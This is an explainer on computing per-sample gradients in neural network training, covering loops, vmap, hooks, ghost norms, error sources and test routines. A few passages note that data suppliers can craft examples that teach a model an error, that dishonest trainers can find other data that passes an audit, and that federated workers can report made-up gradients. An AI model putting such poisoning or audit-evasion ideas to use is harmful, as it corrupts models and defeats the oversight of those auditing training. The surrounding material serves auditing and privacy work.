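# Per-sample gradients in neural network training: how to compute them, and how they serve to audit or corrupt stochastic gradient descent

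## What a per-sample gradient is and why ordinary training discards it

A per-sample gradient is the gradient of a neural network's loss on one training example with respect to the network's parameters. It contains one number per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss on that example changes as that parameter changes. Ordinary training software computes only the sum or average of these gradients over a group of examples. Researchers who recover the individual gradients can investigate which examples changed a model, whether a supposedly private training run is private, and whether a training record names the data that was actually used. Per-sample gradients also matter to anyone trying to corrupt a model through its training, because they do so by changing what goes into the sum.

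### Loss, gradient and update

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most of them are weights, which are stored in matrices. Each layer multiplies its input by its weight matrix, usually adds an offset, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function to the next layer. A training example pairs an input with the desired output, such as an image and the digit it shows. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's actual output is from the desired one. In *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm*, Alasmary (2026) works through a small network that reads handwritten Arabic digits, using half the squared difference between output and target, summed over the outputs, as the loss.

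A neural network's weights sit inside nested nonlinear functions, so they can't be solved for algebraically, as the parameters of a straight-line fit can. Training instead improves them in small steps, using the gradient of the loss to choose the direction. If the gradient's entry for some weight is 3, raising that weight by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the weights therefore lowers the loss. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute all the entries at once. After a forward pass from input to loss, it applies the chain rule from the last layer back to the first, reusing at each layer the results from the layer after it.

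A trainer could compute the gradient over the whole dataset before each step, but with the 60,000 images in Alasmary's example that allows one update per pass through the data. Going one example at a time allows 60,000 cheap updates, each of which may make the network worse on the other images. The usual compromise is a batch of B examples drawn at random, with B commonly between 32 and 256. At B = 128, one pass gives 469 updates, and each of them follows the rule

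new parameters = old parameters − η × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_B) / B

where g_i is the per-sample gradient of example i and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. (Some textbooks, Alasmary's among them, keep that name for B = 1, but most people now use it for batches too.) The random batch stands in for the dataset, and over many draws its gradient equals the full gradient on average.

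The definition of g_i assumes that one example's loss does not depend on the other examples in its batch. This is usually true, but not with batch normalisation layers, which rescale each example's values by the mean and spread of the whole batch. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), which uses per-sample gradients to look for labelling errors, states that one backward pass is enough for all the examples on the condition that the network has no such layers. What counts as one example is also a choice. For a language model it is typically a whole sequence of text, and g_i is then the sum of contributions from every position in the sequence.

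### Where the separate gradients disappear

Take a single 2-by-2 weight matrix and a batch of two examples with these gradients:

```
g_1 =  3  0       g_2 =  -2  2       g_1 + g_2 =  1  2
       6  0               0  0                    6  0
```

SGD uses only the sum on the right, divided by two. Example 1 alone would have lowered the top-left weight, since its entry there is 3, and example 2 alone would have raised it. Only an entry of 1 remains, which doesn't show that the two examples' entries had opposite signs.

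The addition happens inside a matrix multiplication. For one example, the weight gradient is a product of the layer input A and the output gradient G, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For a batch, the software stacks all the inputs into one matrix and all the output gradients into another, then multiplies the two. Each entry of the product is a sum over examples, so if two examples contribute −2 and 3, the processor stores 1. In Alasmary's derivation, the result has the shape of the weight matrix regardless of batch size.

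*ZEMA* (Dadsetan, Rosati and Rudzicz, 2026) describes how this happens on the chip. The paper concerns an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into updates) that needs to know how much the gradients differ across the examples in a batch, which is information the multiplication discards. The processor keeps the running total in its registers and writes it to memory once. When the data are text, it sums over all the tokens in the batch without separating one example from the next. So g_1 and g_2 never exist separately in memory, but A and G do for a while, and methods for recovering the per-sample gradients start from them.

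The individual gradients also cannot be recovered from their sum. Two 2-by-2 gradients contain eight unknown numbers, and the sum gives only four equations. If the two gradients had instead been (1, 0; 6, 0) and (0, 2; 0, 0), with a semicolon between rows, the sum would be the same, and so would the trained model.

*Efficient Computation of Hessian Matrices in TensorFlow* (Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a model that multiplies four inputs by four weights and adds up the results, so the gradient for each example is its input. When the inputs (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 3, 4, 5) are supplied together, TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, returns only the sum of the two gradients, (3, 5, 7, 9). Getting the two gradients separately required calling the function once per example, which becomes very slow for large datasets.

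Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, noted that most frameworks did not support computing gradients for individual examples. PyTorch has since added tools for this, but its ordinary backward pass still produces what its *Per-sample-gradients* tutorial calls an "average" gradient of the batch.

Large training runs add a second summation. In data parallelism, several machines hold identical copies of the model, each processes its own share of the batch, and they average their gradients before updating. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) tests this on a batch split four ways and finds that the averaged gradient matches the one from a single machine to within 1.49 × 10⁻⁸, which is rounding error. But each machine has already summed over its own examples before it sends anything, and as Dadsetan and colleagues point out, any measure of the spread among examples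 has to be taken before the exchange.

### Norm and inner product

Most of the uses of per-sample gradients need only two kinds of number computed from them.

The norm of a per-sample gradient is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Multiplied by the learning rate, it gives the distance that a step on that example alone would move the parameters. In the running example, g_1 has norm √45, about 6.7, and g_2 has norm √8, about 2.8. At a learning rate of 0.01, a step on example 1 alone would therefore move the parameters by 0.067, and a step on example 2 alone by 0.028. Goodfellow wanted norms for training schemes that draw examples with large gradients more often. A trainer also needs them to limit any one example's share of an update by scaling down gradients whose norm exceeds a ceiling. The norm of the summed gradient can't replace them, since it is √41, about 6.4, which is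 less than the norm of g_1 alone because the two gradients partly cancel.

The inner product concerns pairs. Multiply the two gradients entry by entry and add up the results: 3 × (−2) + 0 × 2 + 6 × 0 + 0 × 0 = −6. Its meaning comes from a short derivation that Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, use to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. Close to the current parameters, the loss on example 2 changes by roughly the inner product of g_2 with the change in the parameters. A step on example 1 changes the parameters by −η × g_1. Substituting one into the other gives

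change in the loss on example 2 ≈ −η × (g_1 · g_2)

At η = 0.01 this comes to −0.01 × (−6), so a step on example 1 raises the loss on example 2 by about 0.06. If the inner product were positive, the step would lower that loss. The inner product of g_1 with itself is its squared norm, 45, so the same step lowers example 1's own loss by about 0.45.

The first-order estimate of a batch's effect on the loss is a sum with one term per example, so it can be divided among the examples. Garima and colleagues remark that there is no obvious way to divide the exact change in loss. If SGD steps on the average of g_1 and g_2, the loss on example 2 falls by about 0.01. Its own gradient accounts for a fall of 0.04 and example 1's for a rise of 0.03. The alternative pair of gradients from above has the same sum, but its inner product is zero, so neither example has any first-order effect on the other. Because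 both pairs produce the same update, it is impossible to tell from the update alone whether the examples conflict.

The 0.06 is a first-order estimate, so it is only approximate. Garima and colleagues compared predicted with actual changes in loss, update by update, for 100 test images on a digit classifier of 240,000 parameters, and found a correlation of 0.978. That is high, but a correlation shows that the two move together, not that their sizes agree, and the team had chosen lower learning rates for its experiments with this model, which helps the approximation. The approximation was much less reliable in *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026), a study of numerical instability in the backward pass of Google's language model Gemma-4. The test was to move some of the weights in the model's lowest block against the gradient and divide the actual fall in the loss by the predicted one. Even at the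 higher of the study's two numerical precisions, the gradient predicted the loss only within a very small radius of the original weights.

The same study used the cosine to measure how closely the gradients of different prompts align. The cosine is the inner product of two gradients divided by both norms, and it ranges from −1 to 1. The mean for text prompts was 0.018. The gradients in the running example conflict far more than this average, with a cosine of about −0.32. If near-zero values are typical, a step on one example has little effect on most others, and an audit mostly involves looking for the examples that strongly affect each other.

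The formula with −η × g_1 is for plain SGD. Most people who train language models use some version of Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter separately. In that case, one has to take the inner product of g_2 with the actual change in the parameters instead.

### The cost of keeping everything

A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. For a model with one billion parameters at 4 bytes each, a gradient takes 4 GB, and ordinary training needs room for only one. Storing a separate gradient for each example in a batch of 32 takes 128 GB for a single update. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026), a paper on valuing training data, describes memory use that grows with batch size times parameter count as prohibitive. Small networks don't have this problem. Alasmary's digit reader has 2,778 parameters, so all 128 gradients of a batch would fit in about 1.4 MB.

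For large models, researchers mostly avoid building and storing the gradients in full. *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026) uses only the gradients of the small matrices that its fine-tuning method adds to the last layer. *INFUSER* (2026), which trains language models on questions they generate themselves, processes the questions one at a time and reuses a single gradient-sized buffer. This saves memory but loses the speed of processing many examples together. *Adaptive Optimization with Examplewise Gradients* (2021) works layer by layer. It extracts the statistics it needs from one layer's gradients, then discards those gradients before moving to the next layer, so the extra memory depends on the size of a layer and not on the depth of the network.

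Storage also takes time, since the chip has to write all those numbers and read them back. In the pretraining runs of Dadsetan and colleagues, a direct implementation that stored the gradients in memory took 1.59 times as long per step as AdamW, a common version of Adam. The ratio fell to 1.046 after they rewrote the calculation to keep each example's contribution in registers and made the exchange between machines more efficient. However, they needed only the spread of the gradients, and someone who needs the gradients themselves cannot save time this way.

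### Who can see and change what

The trainer runs the software and so has access to the data, the parameters at every step, and A and G for every layer, which are enough to compute any g_i the trainer wants. The trainer also decides which examples enter each batch and what happens to their gradients before they are summed. The trainer can therefore find and remove an example that pushes the model in a strange direction, and can just as easily give a chosen example extra weight.

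A supplier of data, such as a website or a labelling contractor, usually sees neither the model nor the rest of the batch. The supplier can influence training only through the content of the examples, so it can produce only gradients that some actual input and label yield at the current parameters. A supplier with a similar model to experiment on can estimate those gradients in advance. The estimates help both to design a canary, an example planted to test whether training leaves a detectable trace of it, and to write an example that teaches the model an error.

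Workers compute gradients on their own share of the data and report them. Inside one company's data centre, they are the trainer's own machines. The distinction between worker and trainer matters when the workers belong to other people, as when several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. Such a worker receives the current parameters, can compute the separate gradients of its own examples, and sends back only their sum or average. A server that receives (1, 2; 6, 0) cannot determine from those four numbers whether they came from g_1 and g_2, from some other pair, or from no data at all. The worker can therefore inspect its own examples and limit their influence before reporting, but it can also report a gradient that it made up.

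An outside auditor works from checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters that the trainer saved during the run, and sometimes also has a record of the batches. The auditor can compute an example's gradient at a checkpoint without access to the training system, but cannot alter the run or see the parameters between checkpoints. Garima and colleagues note that the same calculation works for an example that was never in the training set, in which case it describes the effect the example would have had. A gradient computed at a checkpoint is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the example was used in training. If the record is complete enough, the auditor can test whether a recorded batch produces the next set of parameters, but a dishonest trainer can run the same test beforehand to find other data that would pass.

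## Computing the full gradient of every example and checking it

There are three common ways to compute g_1 to g_B separately. A loop runs the network on one example at a time. Vectorised differentiation runs the same one-example calculation on the whole batch in parallel. Hooks save A and G during an ordinary training step, and the software then multiplies them example by example. All three should give the same numbers, so the loop, which is slow but hard to get wrong, can be used to check the other two.

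### One example at a time

In a batch of one, the sum has a single term, so the ordinary backward pass returns a per-sample gradient. A loop over the examples runs a forward and a backward pass on each one, copies the gradient, and clears the stored gradient before the next example. It is easy to forget to clear it, and PyTorch then adds each new gradient to the one already stored, so the second result is g_1 + g_2 instead of g_2.

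The loop requires no layer-specific code and works with almost any model that accepts a batch of one. It is slow because a GPU can perform thousands of multiplications at once, and one small image uses only a fraction of that capacity. Dangel, Kunstner and Hennig (2019), in *BackPACK*, point out that the loop replaces each matrix-matrix multiplication with many matrix-vector multiplications, which are much less efficient.

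Rochette, Manoel and Tramel (2019), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a faster variant that they credit to Goodfellow. Each example gets its own copy of the model, and the copies run in parallel. The copies can share one set of stored parameters, which avoids using extra memory for parameters, but each collects its own gradient. Nilsen and colleagues used a similar method in TensorFlow but actually duplicated the parameters, so memory use grows with the batch size.

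### Vectorised differentiation

PyTorch and JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, can write the parallel version automatically. Both have transforms, which take a function and return another function. The transform `grad` turns a function that computes a loss into one that computes the gradient of that loss. The transform `vmap` turns a function for one example into a function for a batch, by adding a dimension to every operation inside it. Applying one after the other gives per-sample gradients, as PyTorch's *torch.func Whirlwind Tour* (2025) demonstrates. In PyTorch the whole calculation is short:

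```python
from torch.func import functional_call, grad, vmap

params = {name: p.detach() for name, p in model.named_parameters()}

def loss_one(params, x, y):
    out = functional_call(model, params, (x.unsqueeze(0),))
    return loss_fn(out, y.unsqueeze(0))

g = vmap(grad(loss_one), in_dims=(None, 0, 0))(params, X, Y)
```

The function `loss_one` computes the loss on one example, and `unsqueeze(0)` wraps that example in a batch of one because the model expects a batch. With `in_dims=(None, 0, 0)`, all examples share the parameters, while the inputs X and the targets Y are split along their first dimension. The result has one entry per parameter array, with an extra leading dimension of length B. For the 2-by-2 weight matrix and two examples of the previous section, that entry would be a 2-by-2-by-2 array, with g_1 in the first slice and g_2 in the second. The JAX version of the last line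 uses `jax.vmap`, `jax.grad` and `in_axes`.

The function must be pure, meaning its output depends only on its inputs and it has no side effects. For example, a model that appends to a Python list as it runs may fail. The PyTorch tutorial on per-sample gradients also warns that some operations can be slow because they have no `vmap` rule yet.

### Saving layer inputs and output gradients

Hooks rely on a formula for each type of layer. For a fully connected layer, S = AW, the formula takes two lines to derive. If A is a row of inputs, output k is

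S_k = A_1 × W_1k + A_2 × W_2k + …

The weight W_jk appears only in output k, where A_j multiplies it. Raising W_jk by a small amount therefore raises S_k by A_j times that amount, and the loss changes by G_k for each unit of change in S_k. By the chain rule,

gradient of the loss with respect to W_jk = A_j × G_k

The full matrix of these products is A-transpose times G, or AᵀG. In the running example, the layer input of example 1 is (1, 2) and its output gradient is (3, 0). Example 2 has (2, 0) and (−1, 1). The products are:

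```
g_1:  1×3  1×0     3  0        g_2:  2×(-1)  2×1     -2  2
      2×3  2×0  =  6  0              0×(-1)  0×1  =   0  0
```

These are the two gradients from before. The ordinary backward pass stacks the rows, so that A is (1, 2; 2, 0) and G is (3, 0; −1, 1), and the same formula gives AᵀG = (1, 2; 6, 0), the sum. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Per-sample gradient, should we design each layer differently?* shows how little has to change in the code. PyTorch's `einsum` function describes a product by naming its dimensions, and the ordinary gradient is `'ni,nj->ij'`, where n numbers the examples. Because n is missing on the right, the function sums over it. Writing `'ni,nj->nij'` keeps the examples apart. (PyTorch stores its weight matrices the other way round, so there the product is GᵀA, which is the same matrix transposed.)

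A hook is a function that the framework calls whenever a layer finishes its forward or backward pass. *Opacus* (Yousefpour, Shilov and colleagues, 2021) describes a PyTorch library for private training that saves A with a forward hook, catches G with a backward hook, and multiplies them with one `einsum` per layer. BackPACK, Dangel and colleagues' library, also inserts its calculation into the normal backward pass. Both libraries do some work twice, since PyTorch still computes the sum. Dangel and colleagues consider the extra time small compared with the loop, because most of the time goes into passing G from layer to layer.

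PyTorch's developers later built a prototype called ExpandedWeights, which skips computing the summed weight gradient and doesn't store inputs it doesn't need. PyTorch's *An Efficient Way to Compute Per Sample Gradients* reports that the prototype ran at least twice as fast as Opacus's hooks, which use the same formulas. At a batch size of 256, Opacus ran out of memory in both tests, but the prototype did not.

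### Rules for other layers

For text, each sequence has one row of A and one row of G per token, and AᵀG adds up the products of all the rows. If (1, 2) and (2, 0) were two tokens of a single text instead of two examples, that text's gradient would be the sum, (1, 2; 6, 0). *Gradient Prediction with Control Variates in the Cheap-Forward Regime* (2025) uses the rule in this form. In a transformer, the architecture of most language models, each row's product is not the gradient of that token, as Roulet and Agarwala (2025) explain in *Per-example Gradients*. Attention layers mix information between tokens, so a token's row of G includes its effect on the loss at other tokens.

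A convolution slides a small filter along its input and applies the same weights at every position. Take the input (1, 2, 0, 3) and a filter with two weights. The filter sees the windows (1, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 3), and produces one output from each. If the output gradients are 1, 0 and −1, the filter's gradient is 1 × (1, 2) + 0 × (2, 0) − 1 × (0, 3) = (1, −1). With the windows as the rows of A, this sum is again AᵀG. Because the windows overlap, writing them out for a 3-by-3 filter on an image copies most values nine times. Rochette and colleagues avoid the copies by calling the framework's own convolution function with the output gradient in place of the filter. They give each example its own group of channels so that the gradients are not summed across the batch. The padding stays the same, but the values of stride (the distance between windows) and dilation (the distance between the values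 inside a window) must be swapped. A stride above one can also produce more entries than the filter has, and the extra entries must be discarded.

An embedding layer is a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Looking up a token is the same as multiplying the table by a vector that has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so an example's gradient is zero except in the rows of the tokens it contains. In "the cat saw the dog", the gradient in the row for "the" is the sum of the output gradients at the first and fourth positions, and the rows for the other three words each contain the output gradient from one position. Storing the gradient as a full table wastes memory. With 50,000 tokens and 768 numbers per row, each example's gradient takes 154 MB, and for a text of 512 tokens about 99% of it is zeros. Many language models also use this table to produce their output, in which case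 the table's gradient is the sum of the contributions from both uses.

Layer normalisation rescales the values at each position using their own mean and spread, then multiplies them by learned scales and adds learned offsets. For a position with normalised values (1, −1) and output gradient (3, 2), the gradient of the scales is the entrywise product, (3, −2), and the gradient of the offsets is the output gradient itself, (3, 2). Summing each over an example's positions gives that example's gradients. A hook that saves the layer's raw input has to normalise it again before multiplying it by the output gradient. Offset gradients in fully connected layers follow the same rule as the offset gradients here.

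Low-rank adapters reduce the number of parameters trained when fine-tuning a large model. The trainer freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices, P and Q, so that the layer computes S = AW + APQ. The input to Q is AP, so the gradient of Q is (AP)ᵀG. The output of P passes through Q, so the gradient at P's output is GQᵀ and the gradient of P is AᵀGQᵀ. Many implementations also multiply PQ by a fixed constant, which then multiplies both gradients. For a 4,096-by-4,096 layer with thin matrices of width 8, the adapter has 65,536 entries and W has 16.8 million, 256 times as many. Trainers usually start Q at zero, which makes the gradient of P zero for every example at the first step. These zeros are correct, though anyone seeing them for the first time is likely to suspect a bug.

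### Time, memory and the choice of method

The table gives published timings. In December 2019, Rochette and colleagues tested two well-known image classifiers on an Nvidia P100 GPU. In December 2021, Yousefpour and colleagues timed single passes through the CIFAR-10 image collection on an Nvidia A100, using a network of 605,226 parameters. The two PyTorch rows come from versions of the same tutorial, which used 64 random images and a network of about 1.2 million parameters on an unnamed build machine.

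| Test | Ordinary training | Loop | A and G saved | vmap or copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rochette and colleagues, AlexNet, 20 batches of 16 | 0.75 s | 30.17 s | 2.03 s | 3.08 s (copies) |
| Rochette and colleagues, VGG16, 20 batches of 8 | 1.95 s | 37.20 s | 5.59 s | 4.63 s (copies) |
| Yousefpour and colleagues, batch size 16 | 11.07 s | 198.35 s | 32.02 s | 10.20 s (JAX) |
| Yousefpour and colleagues, batch size 256 | 1.07 s | 192.27 s | 2.45 s | 2.91 s (JAX) |
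| Yousefpour and colleagues, batch size 2,048 | 0.79 s | 192.76 s | 1.89 s | 2.60 s (JAX) |
| PyTorch, build machine, page updated July 2025 | – | 63.69 ms | – | 3.40 ms |
| PyTorch, earlier version, Google Colab | – | 79.86 ms | – | 12.93 ms |

On these image networks, the fast methods mostly take two to three times as long as ordinary training, and the loop takes anywhere from 18 to more than 200 times as long. The loop's relative slowdown grows with batch size, because larger batches speed up everything except the loop. Neither hooks nor `vmap` is clearly faster. The timings from Yousefpour and colleagues also include the clipping and noise of private training, and they compare whole libraries as much as methods. JAX was faster than ordinary PyTorch at a batch size of 16, even though it did more work, because it compiles the program first. That compilation made its first pass through the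 data take up to 101 times as long as a later one.

Some layers take much longer than the table suggests. Training a recurrent network on film reviews took 25 to 30 times as long with Opacus as with ordinary training, mostly because Opacus replaces PyTorch's recurrent layers with slower ones. Computing the per-sample gradients roughly doubled the time. In tests of single layers, the Opacus team measured up to 5.5 times the normal running time for fully connected layers and up to 49 times for embeddings.

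Memory is often the tighter limit. Opacus stores all B per-sample gradients as well as the layer's parameters, so memory use rises by a factor of about B/2 when the data passing through the layer are comparatively small. Yousefpour and colleagues measured factors of up to 129 for fully connected layers and 334 for embeddings, but no more than 1.5 for normalisation and attention layers.

Long sequences change this calculation. Training already keeps the input of every layer until the backward pass, which takes L rows per example for a sequence of L tokens. Roulet and Agarwala note that in a layer with F outputs, a per-sample gradient takes less memory than the saved input when L is greater than F. With 4,096 tokens and 1,024 outputs, it takes a quarter of the memory. They used `vmap` on Google's TPU v5e chips to train with a version of Adam that averages the squares of the per-sample gradients.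 Peak memory hardly changed for a transformer of 1.2 billion parameters, and at most doubled across seven standard workloads. Training slowed modestly for the three transformers among the seven and more for some of the others. These memory figures depend on the software being able to square each layer's gradients and then discard them. An auditor who wants to keep every g_i still needs memory for B times the size of the model.

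Processing the batch in chunks reduces peak memory use. A trainer can split 128 examples into eight chunks of 16 and discard each chunk's gradients after using them. The result is the same as for the whole batch if the examples are independent. Opacus has this built in, and PyTorch's `vmap` accepts a chunk size. Restricting the calculation to some layers saves more memory. In the tutorial's network, a single fully connected layer has 98% of the parameters, so all 64 gradients take 307 MB in full but under 5 MB for the two convolutional layers. This restriction loses nothing if the trainer has frozen the other layers, as was common in early private training, when many teams trained only the last layers of an existing network. If the other layers are also learning, an audit of the chosen layers will miss an example's effect on the others, which can be large.

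`vmap` is the better choice for new research code and unusual layers because nobody has to derive a formula. Hooks suit standard layers in an existing training program and have the advantage of using the A and G of the actual training step. The loop is good enough for a few dozen examples, and also for very large models with long texts, where a single example may fully occupy the chip. Someone who needs only norms or inner products can usually compute them without storing the gradients.

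### How the result goes wrong

Batch normalisation leaves no separate loss for each example. Hooks still return one matrix per example, and the matrices still add up to the ordinary gradient, but the row of G for example 1 includes that example's effect on the other examples' losses. The loop gives a different result because it normalises each example by itself, or, in a fully connected network, PyTorch stops with an error because a single value has no spread. Opacus rejects these layers, and Roulet and Agarwala removed them from their workloads. Rochette and colleagues suggest instance normalisation instead, which uses only the example's own values. Switching the network to evaluation mode also makes the examples independent, because batch normalisation then uses stored averages, but the gradients are no longer those of the function being trained.

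Contrastive losses have the same problem. For example, they can train a model to match an image with its own caption and not with the other captions in the batch. In a batch of one, the only caption is the right one, so the usual form of the loss is zero for any parameters, and both the loop and `vmap` return zero gradients. The problem is harder to spot with load-balancing losses. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many sub-networks, and the loss includes a penalty if some sub-networks get more of the batch than others. Suppose all of example 1's tokens go to one sub-network and all of example 2's go to another. Together the examples are balanced, but each is completely unbalanced on its own, so the loop computes a penalty gradient that the real update does not contain. One can leave the penalty out, or hold the rest of the batch fixed and differentiate one example's term.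 The two methods give different gradients, so a published audit should state which it used.

Scaling errors are easier to fix. Most training code averages the loss over the batch, so every row of G already contains a factor of 1/B and a hook returns g_i / B. The error shows up as a constant ratio of B between the loop's gradients and the hooks'. In the running example, hooks would give (1.5, 0; 3, 0) for g_1, with a norm of about 3.4 instead of 6.7. If the trainer meant to scale down every gradient with a norm above 5, this one would be left unchanged, which is the kind of implementation error that a privacy audit can expose. Opacus has the user specify whether the loss is a sum or a mean, because this can't be detected automatically.

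Language model training often averages the loss over tokens, and then the ratio varies with the length of the text. For a batch with one text of 100 tokens and one of 900, the batch loss divides by 1,000, while the loop divides by 100 for the short text and by 900 for the long one. The loop's gradients are therefore too large by factors of 10 and 1.11, and no single constant corrects both. Training in 16-bit precision can add another constant factor, since many programs multiply the loss by a large number such as 65,536 to keep small gradients from rounding to zero, and hooks record the multiplied values.

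Dropout sets a random selection of values inside the network to zero during training, normally with a different selection, or mask, for each example. PyTorch's `vmap` raises an error at a random operation unless the user has chosen either one mask for all examples or a separate mask for each. In JAX, passing one random key gives a shared mask, and passing a batch of keys gives separate ones. A shared mask makes the gradients look more alike than they are in training. Even with separate masks, a loop or `vmap` draws new ones, so its gradients don't add up to the trainer's update, and two runs on the same batch give different gradients. Hooks avoid this problem, but anyone who recomputes the gradients afterwards needs the saved state of the random number generator.

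Trainers often pack several short documents into one sequence to avoid wasted space, which makes it unclear what counts as one example. All the methods then return one gradient for the whole sequence. If the model prevents documents from attending to each other, computing AᵀG over only one document's rows gives that document's gradient. If it doesn't, a later document's loss depends on the earlier ones, and the rows can't be divided cleanly between documents. To check, one can run a document alone with the same position numbers and compare the gradients. The definition of an example matters most when a trainer limits each example's influence, because a limit per sequence does not protect the author of a long document that spans five sequences.

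When several machines share a batch, the wrapper that averages their gradients can interfere with computing per-example gradients. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026), which uses `vmap` and a related transform in PyTorch, recommends applying them to the plain network inside the wrapper, because they are incompatible with the wrapper's synchronisation. After synchronisation, every machine holds the same averaged gradient. The scaling factor also changes, because each machine averages the loss over only its own examples. With 128 examples on four machines, each loss is a mean over 32, so hooks return g_i / 32, and multiplying by 128 makes the gradients four times too large.

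Rounding causes smaller errors, but they grow when gradients cancel. The bfloat16 format, common in training, keeps about two to three significant digits, and between 256 and 512 it can store only even numbers. If two examples contribute 300 and −299 to a weight's gradient, the true sum is 1, but bfloat16 stores −299 as −300, so the stored gradients sum to zero. The ordinary backward pass usually adds in higher precision and rounds once at the end, so it gets 1. Even with multiplications in 8-bit integers, the method in *Gradient Prediction with Control Variates in the Cheap-Forward Regime* accounted for about 98% of the variance of the per-example gradients in a model of 124 million parameters trained from scratch. On large pretrained models, a few unusually large layer inputs broke the integer scaling, and the multiplications were done in bfloat16 instead.

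### A test routine

The PyTorch tutorial checks the `vmap` result against the loop and accepts a difference of up to 0.12 in any entry, plus a tiny relative tolerance. An earlier version accepted only 0.003, and neither version explains the choice. A tolerance of 0.12 makes this a weak test, because an array of zeros would pass for any layer whose gradient entries are all smaller than 0.12 in magnitude.

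A better test starts with a small model that has the same types of layer as the real one, run in double precision on one machine with dropout switched off. The batch should include texts of different lengths, to reveal errors in averaging over tokens, and a repeated word, to reveal errors in the embedding rule. The batch size B should differ from every other dimension, because some recurrent layers put the batch second, and if B equals the sequence length, code that mixes up the two will run without raising an error. The parameters should be random, including any adapter matrices that would normally start at zero.

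The main check compares each example's gradient, layer by layer, with the gradient from the batch-size-one loop. The relative error is the norm of the difference divided by the norm of the loop's gradient, with a small absolute tolerance for gradients that are zero. In double precision, correct code usually agrees to within about 10⁻⁸ or better. A missing factor of B gives an error near or above one half, but a load-balancing penalty with a small weight may give an error of only 10⁻³, which double precision makes easier to distinguish from rounding error.

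The per-sample gradients should also add up to the gradient from an ordinary backward pass, or to B times that gradient if the loss is a mean. This check can't replace the loop, because wrong gradients can have the right sum, as the false pair from the previous section does, (1, 0; 6, 0) and (0, 2; 0, 0). Gradients computed with hooks pass almost automatically, even with batch normalisation, because hooks split up the product that makes the ordinary gradient. For `vmap`, the sum is a more useful check than the loop, because `vmap` and the loop run the same one-example function and will agree even if that function leaves something out.

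A third test is to replace example 2 with something else and check that g_1 stays the same. Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that Opacus cannot verify in general that a model keeps its examples independent, and PyTorch's developers learned from the Opacus team that their prototype had let some forbidden interactions through. The test takes one extra run and needs no list of known bad layers. When hooks compute the gradients, it catches batch normalisation and contrastive losses directly. It is uninformative with `vmap`, which runs each example alone anyway.

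Once the small model passes, the same comparisons need repeating with the real run's precision and number of machines. A reasonable tolerance is a few times the rounding error, which one can measure by running the loop in both double and working precision on the same parameters and comparing the results. The error in the summed gradient should be measured relative to the sum of the per-example gradient norms, because gradients that cancel can leave a sum so small that harmless rounding looks like a serious mistake.

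## Computing only norms and inner products, without storing the gradients

For a layer that receives one input vector per example, the norm of the weight gradient follows from two much smaller norms. Every entry of AᵀG is a product A_j × G_k, so the sum of the squared entries splits into two factors:

squared norm of g_i = (A_1² + A_2² + …) × (G_1² + G_2² + …)

In the running example, example 1 has layer input (1, 2) and output gradient (3, 0), so the squared norm of g_1 is 5 × 9 = 45. Example 2 gives 4 × 2 = 8. Goodfellow published this identity in 2015. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it takes 8,192 squarings per example instead of 16.8 million, and A and G are already available during the backward pass. Goodfellow treats the offsets as weights on an extra input that always equals 1. In example 1, this raises the first factor to 6 and the squared norm to 54. The additional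 9 is the squared norm of the offset gradient (3, 0). The squared norm for the whole model is the sum of its layers' squared norms.

### Examples with several rows

Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, extended the identity to texts. They named their method ghost clipping because the per-sample gradient is "the ghost that never explicitly appears", and a norm computed this way is a ghost norm. A text's gradient is the sum of one product per token, and squaring a sum produces cross terms, so there is one term for every pair of tokens s and t:

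squared norm of AᵀG = sum over all s and t of (A_s · A_t) × (G_s · G_t)

Here A_s is row s of A. The first factors fill the matrix AAᵀ and the second fill GGᵀ. For a text of T tokens, both matrices are T by T, however wide the layer is. Suppose the two rows of the running example are two tokens of one text:

```
AAᵀ =  5  2      GGᵀ =   9  -3      entrywise product =  45  -6
       2  4             -3   2                           -6   8
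```

The entries of the product add up to 41, which matches the squared norm of the text's gradient, (1, 2; 6, 0), since 1 + 4 + 36 = 41. Adding the squared norms of the two tokens' gradients gives 53, because it counts only the diagonal entries. Multiplying the squared norms of the full matrices A and G gives 9 × 11 = 99. This product is never lower than the true squared norm, so a trainer who uses it to limit an example's influence will do so at least as strictly as intended.

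The diagonal sum is more dangerous because it can be too low. If all 2,048 tokens of a text had the same row of A and the same row of G, the text's gradient norm would be 2,048 times that of one token, but the diagonal sum would put it at only √2,048, or about 45, times. A trainer relying on this estimate to limit gradient norms would allow that text a norm about 45 times the intended limit.

For images, the rows are the windows of the convolution. For an embedding table, A_s · A_t is 1 if positions s and t contain the same token and 0 otherwise, so in "the cat saw the dog" the only nonzero cross terms come from the first and fourth positions. Offsets need a separate calculation, as *Zero redundancy distributed learning with differential privacy* (2023) points out, because their gradient is the sum of the rows of G. Offsets and normalisation layers have so few parameters that building and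 storing their gradients in full takes very little memory or computation.

The formula is exact in real arithmetic. In low precision, large positive and negative terms can nearly cancel, and rounding can even make the squared norm negative. This can't happen when software stores the gradient and squares its entries. Summing the terms in 32-bit precision usually avoids the problem. The formula also requires that examples be processed independently, so batch normalisation invalidates ghost norms, just as it invalidates per-sample gradients computed with hooks.

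### Inner products

The inner product of two gradients has the same structure. When each example has one row, it equals the inner product of the two layer inputs times the inner product of the two output gradients. For g_1 and g_2, this is 2 × (−3) = −6, as before. For two texts, software takes the inner product of each row of one text with each row of the other, so the two matrices have one row per token of the first text and one column per token of the second.

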